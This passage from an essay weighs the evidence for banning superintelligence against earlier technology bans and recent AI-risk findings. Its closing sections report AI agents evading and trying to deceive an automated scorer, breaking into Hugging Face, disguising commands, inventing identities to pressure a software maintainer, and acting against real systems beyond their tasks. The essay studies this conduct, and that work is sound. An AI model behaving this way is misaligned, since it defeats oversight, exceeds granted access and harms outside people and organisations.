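| 1,000 | 0.1% | None | None |

The last two columns show how strong new evidence must be to reach the threshold. Evidence of 10 to 1 is ten times as likely to appear if superintelligence is fatal as if it is safe, and multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. If R is 10, experimental evidence of 20 to 1 would raise an estimate of 1 per cent to about 17 per cent and justify a ban. It would raise an estimate of 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, which is too low to justify one. Two people who agree about the experiment and about how bad extinction would be could therefore still disagree about the ban because they started with different estimates.

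R depends mostly on values. Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold, which is based only on the remaining years of people now alive, corresponds to an R of about 0.03. For a delay of a few years, someone who counts all future generations might put R in the thousands or far higher.

The table also shows when a dispute about the probability does not affect the choice. Suppose credible estimates run from 2 to 30 per cent. If R is 100, all of them support a ban, and if R is 1, none does. For some values in between, such as 10, the choice depends on which estimate is right. These figures assume that a ban always works. If it prevented only half of the catastrophes but still eliminated all the benefits, the threshold for an R of 10 would rise from 9 to about 17 per cent.

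### Keeping the option to decide later

A temporary halt sacrifices less than a permanent ban and gives people time to learn. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices such as whether to develop a wild area. Nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards, but people who leave it alone can still develop it later if that proves worthwhile. The economists concluded that decision-makers, even those with no aversion to risk, should discount the expected benefits of an irreversible step to account for the options it destroys.

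The same reasoning favours a reversible halt over both launching superintelligence and relinquishing it. This example keeps the losses of 10 and 100, and assumes that a halt would sacrifice a tenth of the benefits, a loss of 1, and that research during the halt would reveal for certain whether superintelligence is fatal. At a 5 per cent risk, the expected loss is 5 from permitting development, 9.5 from relinquishment and 0.95 from the halt. Evidence of a 5 per cent risk would therefore justify a halt but not relinquishment. The halt has a lower expected loss than permitting development at any risk above 1 per cent.

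This advantage depends on how much people learn. If the research detected a fatal system only half the time and never raised a false alarm, the threshold for a halt would be 2 per cent. If it detected one only a tenth of the time, the threshold would be 9 per cent, the same as for relinquishment. Some lessons may come only from building more capable systems, in which case an early halt would teach people little. This is partly why Bostrom places the best time to pause just before deployment.

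A halt can also be hard to reverse. Officials may set conditions for lifting it that no developer can meet, or a treaty may let any one member keep it in force. Engineers and investors may move on to other work. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the halt becomes permanent even though superintelligence is safe, the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 3.6 per cent. Ending the halt could also be dangerous. Carlsmith mentions an "overhang", in which potential progress builds up during the halt and then reaches an unprepared society all at once.

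Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) advises regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. Carlsmith similarly suggests "building the brakes" for AI, which means preparing to restrain development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Governments could, for example, register large data centres, train inspectors and give themselves the legal power to stop a training run. These steps sacrifice few of AI's benefits, so fairly weak evidence can justify them, provided that someone would use the brakes. Carlsmith accepts that using them might sometimes be a mistake, because the available forms of restraint could do more harm than good even while a significant risk from AI remains.

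### Acting before there is proof

Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it may be a harmful one if AI advances faster than the research on its dangers. Governments that act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures and then find them hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Researchers have robust data on some present harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers from future systems they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

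More time will not necessarily resolve the dispute over probabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Their review covers work published before December 2025, so it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in seven months later.

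The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can neither extrapolate the risk from AI from past cases, as car insurers do, nor calculate it from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of judging such rare events well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it however AI develops. They warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating it in a few hands.

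The computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about the opposite mistake. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that governments that demand a high standard of proof before regulating will tend to neglect some dangers, because companies control much of the access to their own systems, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on events that have never happened. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models, report incidents and allow outside scrutiny.

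Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency and incident reporting, so the disagreement is over stronger measures. They are right that an unsupported figure of 10 per cent cannot justify a ban by itself, though the same criticism applies to anyone who uses a low figure to justify a launch. But a government that permits development is still making a judgement about the risk. If it considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as a needless ban, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 per cent. Resilience does not remove this problem, because a society can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell explain why evidence of danger might be missing, but it would also be missing if there were no danger. Their case is therefore stronger for making companies disclose more information than for banning their work.

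### A duty under international law

Some lawyers think the law does not let governments wait for proof before acting. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Human rights law places no direct duties on private companies, so on this view states must regulate them.

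Whether the duty applies depends on how strong the evidence of a risk must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to a person's life. Loss of control to a future AI system would probably not qualify, so Druzin and colleagues rely on broader interpretations. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, including ones that never cause a death. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, which weakens the case as a precedent. The European Court has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir close to homes, but those were familiar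 physical hazards.

Druzin and colleagues also cite rulings that count against their argument. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The more modest claim that states may take precautions if they wish has firmer support. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal body allowed governments to base health measures on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A state that restricted AI products could use the same defence if a trading partner complained.

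Even if states have this duty, it might not require a ban. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and the duties they describe, such as assessing risks and licensing and supervising dangerous activities, resemble controlled development. They come closest to prohibition when they argue that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm, including any threat of extinction. But they acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

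Enforcement would be difficult in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States does not allow individuals to bring complaints against it before the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but not ratified the underlying treaty. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life binds every state as customary law, whether or not it has joined a treaty. But neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could not normally sue either of them there for breaching that duty.

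## The evidence behind earlier bans

International courts have not settled how strong the evidence of danger must be before states restrict a technology. But governments and scientists have restricted several technologies, some when the danger was well understood and some before anyone had observed harm.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. No such accident had happened, and nobody could say how likely one was. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The halt was voluntary, but researchers appear to have respected it.

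In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end their pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave ignorance of the hazards as the reason for caution, but reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own safeguards. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and keep food and cigarettes out of the room. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers on leaving, and bacteria that tests had shown could not spread outside the laboratory. The participants continued to postpone a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

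Weakened bacteria made it much easier to end the halt. The participants expected them to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", so researchers could pursue nearly all the same questions. Anyone who relied on such bacteria had to test them first, which put the burden of proof on the researcher for the riskier work.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experiments suggested the early fears had been exaggerated. By 1982, bacteria with recombinant DNA were producing insulin for patients. The halt may therefore have been unnecessary, but it delayed only a limited set of experiments, by less than a year, when the technique had no practical uses.

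### Ozone, biological weapons and lasers

The evidence behind the Montreal Protocol of 1987 was much stronger, though less complete than people often remember. The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Later measurements found both CFCs and the expected chlorine compounds in the upper atmosphere.

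In 1985 British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which no model had predicted. When states signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists were still debating whether chlorine, air movements or solar activity caused this "hole", and nobody had firmly established a loss of ozone elsewhere. Research flights that month found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, but the scientists didn't announce it until two weeks after the signing. The negotiators had acted on a well-tested theory and on forecasts of future damage.

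The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it gave developing countries ten more years. In 1990, with better evidence, the parties agreed to end use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Manufacturers could already make spray cans without CFCs. Chemical companies had promising replacements for other uses but weren't yet making them on a large scale.

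Few people disputed the danger of biological weapons. The United States had spent more than two decades developing and testing them when President Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers doubted their military value, because germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It still allows work on vaccines and other defences.

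The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes presented as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The parties had agreed that the weapons were dangerous, but for nearly two decades other states could not prove that the Soviet Union was still making them.

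States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Doctors already knew that lasers could destroy the retina, and American and Chinese manufacturers had built weapons that could do this. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had been consulting military and medical experts since 1989, argued that permanent blindness was a crueller injury than any military purpose required. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy, so they gave up little. Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers since.

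### From a pause on virus research to a funding ban

In 2011 two laboratories produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. About half the people with recorded bird flu infections had died, compared with less than 1 per cent for seasonal flu, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale recalled in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Imperiale sat on the board that advised the US government about the experiments. The board first recommended withholding the exact mutations from general readers, but later supported publishing revised papers.

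In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the government went further and paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox. These accidents showed that even leading laboratories make serious mistakes, though none involved a virus that researchers had deliberately made more dangerous. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review.

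The research in between did not produce a reliable estimate of the risk. Imperiale said that risk estimates for pandemics caused by laboratory accidents have wide margins of error, partly because nobody knows whether laboratories report every accident. Even so, in July 2026 the government replaced case-by-case review with a ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways.

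The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. It bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and could seriously harm society. If a project might fall under the ban, the government can fund it only after an independent panel finds that it does not. The policy does not outlaw privately funded research, and doing so would require further legislation.

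The Covid-19 pandemic changed the politics of high-risk pathogen research more than the evidence about it. Scientists and officials still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and Imperiale said there was no credible evidence that anyone had genetically modified the virus. The harm from the restrictions is easier to see. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that forty projects the US government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict.

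### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal Science, with a 299-page technical report. Nobody has made one, and the researchers thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise their targets partly by shape. The researchers feared that a mirror bacterium might go unrecognised, and could then cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems.

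The argument combines established biology with experiments on mirror molecules, but nobody can observe a mirror organism. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The reversed chemistry might also protect people. The UK Government says in its scientific advice that a mirror bacterium might be unable to invade human cells, and that nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to evade the immune system. The bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use.

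Adamala and Glass, two of the scientists behind the warning, explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began trying to build mirror cells around 2018. They now think such work should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build the organism. Giving up their own research goal is good evidence that they are sincere, though it doesn't make the biology any more certain.

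The proposed restrictions on mirror life would require people to give up little. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that mirror life has no practical benefit. That is probably too strong, since researchers could learn about the origins of life from it. But the more promising uses, such as drugs that last longer in the body, need only mirror molecules, which the restrictions would generally allow.

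The campaign against mirror life has advanced quickly even though no accident has occurred. Several US funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and in July the new US policy explicitly included mirror organisms in its funding ban. But Huxiu reported that, as of September, no government had passed a law against the research.

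Scientists have not agreed on where research on mirror life should stop. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, one participant suggested stopping before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Others thought large technical obstacles might remain even after that step. Several participants said they lacked the evidence needed to assess the threat, and some proposed exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror molecules. These tests could strengthen or weaken the case for a ban without anyone creating a mirror organism.

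### Three patterns in the evidence

| Case | Evidence at the time | Benefit given up | Substitute | Who had to prove their case | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Plausible danger, no known harm | Less than a year of some experiments | Weakened bacteria | Researchers, for riskier work | Graded rules, later relaxed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Decades of weapons tests | Weapons of doubtful military value | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Supporters of the ban | A secret Soviet programme |
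| CFCs, 1987 | Well-tested theory, Antarctic ozone loss with a disputed cause | Cheap and widely used chemicals | Ready for some uses | Supporters of limits | A full phase-out |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Known eye injuries, working weapons | One type of weapon | Many other weapons | Supporters of the ban | No documented widespread use |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Alarming experiments, accidents in other work | Three years of some experiments | Safer methods for some questions | The government, when it imposed the pause | Case-by-case review |
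| Virus research, 2026 | Little new direct evidence | Possibly better preparation for outbreaks | Safer methods for some questions | Researchers | Dispute over the scope |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Argument and tests of mirror molecules | Mostly scientific knowledge | Mirror molecules, ordinary synthetic cells | Anyone who wants to build them | Funding limits, no law |

People seem to accept weaker evidence for a restriction when it requires little sacrifice. The evidence against mirror bacteria was the weakest, and restricting them required one of the smallest sacrifices, while CFCs had large commercial uses and better evidence against them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a ban that gives up less needs a smaller risk to justify it. The 2026 virus policy is the clearest exception. The government acted without much new evidence, even though experts quoted in Infection Control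 Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only seven decisions to compare and people judge the sacrifices differently.

These cases give mixed support to a second pattern, that temporary halts need less evidence than permanent ones. Scientists in 1974 and the US government in 2014 both acted before the work had harmed anyone, and both halts ended. But the 2026 funding ban and the call against mirror bacteria have no end date, and the evidence behind them is not clearly stronger. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to the pattern, since its parties first agreed to halve CFC use and decided to end it only after the evidence had improved.

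A halt can also be permanent in practice. The bioethicist Alta Charo described a 2015 summit on human gene editing at the National Academies workshop. The summit's organisers advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus". Because they never defined the term, Charo considers the moratorium a disguised ban. A condition such as "compelling evidence" of safety has the same weakness unless its supporters say which experiments would count.

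Substitutes and narrow definitions made agreement easier in most of these cases. Companies could replace CFCs, and armies could keep every laser not designed to blind. Poor definitions have had the opposite effect. Charo said bans on human cloning in the 1990s often covered ordinary laboratory work as well as the cloning of babies, and a similar mistake may be hurting the tuberculosis projects. But a definition that helps countries agree on a treaty can also make it harder to enforce. The Biological Weapons Convention permits peaceful work, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, which helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons programme.

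### Bans that failed and weapons nobody built

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the bans that governments adopted and forget most of the ones they rejected. A proper test would compare them with failed proposals that had equally good evidence. In 1899, for example, states meeting in The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban was narrow and came before any wide use, but several major powers refused to sign when it came up for renewal in 1907. Aircraft were becoming useful for war, and within a decade they were bombing cities. The ban's short duration and narrow scope were evidently not enough to keep those powers' support once the expected benefit had grown.

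The sample also leaves out cases where governments held back without a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though attempts to ban them by treaty had failed. Weapons that nobody built attract little attention, so history probably contains more restraint than people remember. Some of that restraint had little to do with evidence of danger, because governments also drop projects that are expensive or do not work.

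### How AI compares

The evidence about superintelligence most resembles the evidence about mirror bacteria. Nobody has built either, and some of the people warning about each have worked towards it. Researchers can study less capable AI systems, much as biologists can study mirror molecules. Part of the AI evidence is stronger because researchers can also learn from real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The benefits are very different, however, because drug developers can use mirror molecules without making a mirror cell, whereas AI companies expect to reach superintelligence by improving products they already sell. If earlier decisions are a guide, governments will want much stronger evidence before they give up the benefits of improving those products.

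The Hugging Face break-in also resembles the laboratory accidents of 2014. Both showed that safeguards can fail, although neither was the catastrophe people feared. The US government could halt much of the virus research by withholding grants, but private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government would have to regulate them directly.

Asilomar offers a model for controlled development, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous work and a list of experiments to postpone. It depended on a small scientific community with little money at stake, and on organisms that researchers could weaken. Containing an AI agent could be harder because, unlike a weakened bacterium, it might look for a way out.

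The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), the institute's Aaron Scher uses the Montreal Protocol as a precedent but acknowledges its limits. He compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the chipmaker Nvidia's $4 trillion share value, but these figures measure different things, and he puts the actual difference between the industries at roughly thirtyfold. The scientific difference may matter just as much. Chemists could calculate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, but no comparable theory predicts how likely a more capable AI system is to escape control.

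The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for outlawing a particular use of AI than for stopping superintelligence, because states knew exactly which weapon they were banning and what injury it caused. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer in scale to a ban on superintelligence, and states could probably find large AI data centres more easily than they found Soviet germ laboratories. But Scher considers a ban on AI research much harder to verify. If states could not detect secret research, such a ban might fail as the convention did, even if the evidence of danger were strong.

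## The evidence of AI risk as it stands

Justifying a ban on developing superintelligence requires evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that it could do so soon, and that today's safeguards would not prevent it. If the danger is decades away, governments have time to learn more before they act, and if the safeguards work, controlled development may be enough. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how AI agents behave in tests.

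### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a standard set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents faced an impossible task.

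The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had opened an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

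Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

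Early press coverage was more reassuring. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to a test and may not have considered this cheating. METR later read the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes as it works, and found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran, though only in small and obvious trials. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scorer, but the same tricks could have misled a person who checked the records.

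The investigators worked under unusual limits. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and it could remove confidential details. The records were so long that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the other attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had also trained its agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain some of their teamwork in the attack.

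Even with these limits, the break-in supports an old prediction. Theorists had argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would try to gain access and evade checks if that helped it reach the goal, and hundreds of agents did both to get a pass mark.

### Unsanctioned actions in other tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw comparable behaviour in its own hacking tests later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs, because most of the actions came from a single agent,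 and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to.

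AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents therefore did not have to break out of anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the exercise was fictional.

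The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Impossible tasks seem to trigger it. In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, instructed about 40 agents to obtain the answers to maths problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account, the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the maths test. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents still reached the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

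Some cases don't fit this description. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model looking for a fictional company reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the agent did this because of safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

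Counts of such incidents are harder to interpret than individual incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents by then, and journalists were looking for failures, so the small rise is weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026).

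People have also begun to suspect AI without evidence. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and several other organisations in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security repeated an acquaintance's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators instead found a faulty router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

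### Hacking and biology

An AI agent can do little damage by misbehaving unless it has the necessary skills, and the same skills would help a human attacker. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general aim.

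Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate trials run by experts, it broke through the defences of a web browser and an operating system. These are OpenAI's own results, but the company had little reason to exaggerate them, since the designation obliged it to add safeguards and delayed the release. They are good evidence that AI can now do serious damage to computer systems. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

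The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

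The trial may have found no significant difference because the threat is too small to matter, but it also had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

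The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

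Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests, but the trial is a reason not to infer practical danger from those results. It didn't measure what newer models can do or how much AI helps a trained biologist.

### How near superintelligence may be

The most direct route to superintelligence would be for AI to take over improving AI. Anthropic now measures how far this has gone in its own laboratories on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's research and development at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The company found no area where AI worked fully autonomously.

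A jump from 1 to 26 per cent can make progress look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement would have raised all of them to it. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records, such as staff messages, and no outsider has checked the resulting figures.

The figure also measures AI's share of the work, not how fast the work goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the working time. The figure is therefore consistent with the fact that Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

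METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Its "50 per cent time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks contains too few long ones, so the measure can't reliably track progress beyond that level.

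Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon often extend this trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach a month of full-time work in spring 2027 and a year of such work in mid-2028. At the slower rate of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would reach those lengths in early 2028 and spring 2030. The group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), describes automated AI research leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group presented this as one plausible course of events, and some contributors expected it to take longer.

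A longer time horizon doesn't guarantee that AI can run a research programme. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear measures of success, while much research consists of deciding which question to ask and whether a result means anything. A model that fails half the time also needs a person or another system to notice its failures.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expect it in 2047.

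Much of the gap comes from the definition, because the institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research years before it met that standard in law, teaching and management. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But neither group was predicting a catastrophe, and a system could meet the institute's definition without being a superintelligence.

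Even with a median of 2050, the panel's answers imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent) that such AI will exist by then, with some of that chance falling much earlier. The first warning about CFCs came thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol. At that pace, governments would have time to prepare a treaty on superintelligence if they accepted the 2050 date, but would already be late if they accepted a date before 2030.

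### What AI researchers think

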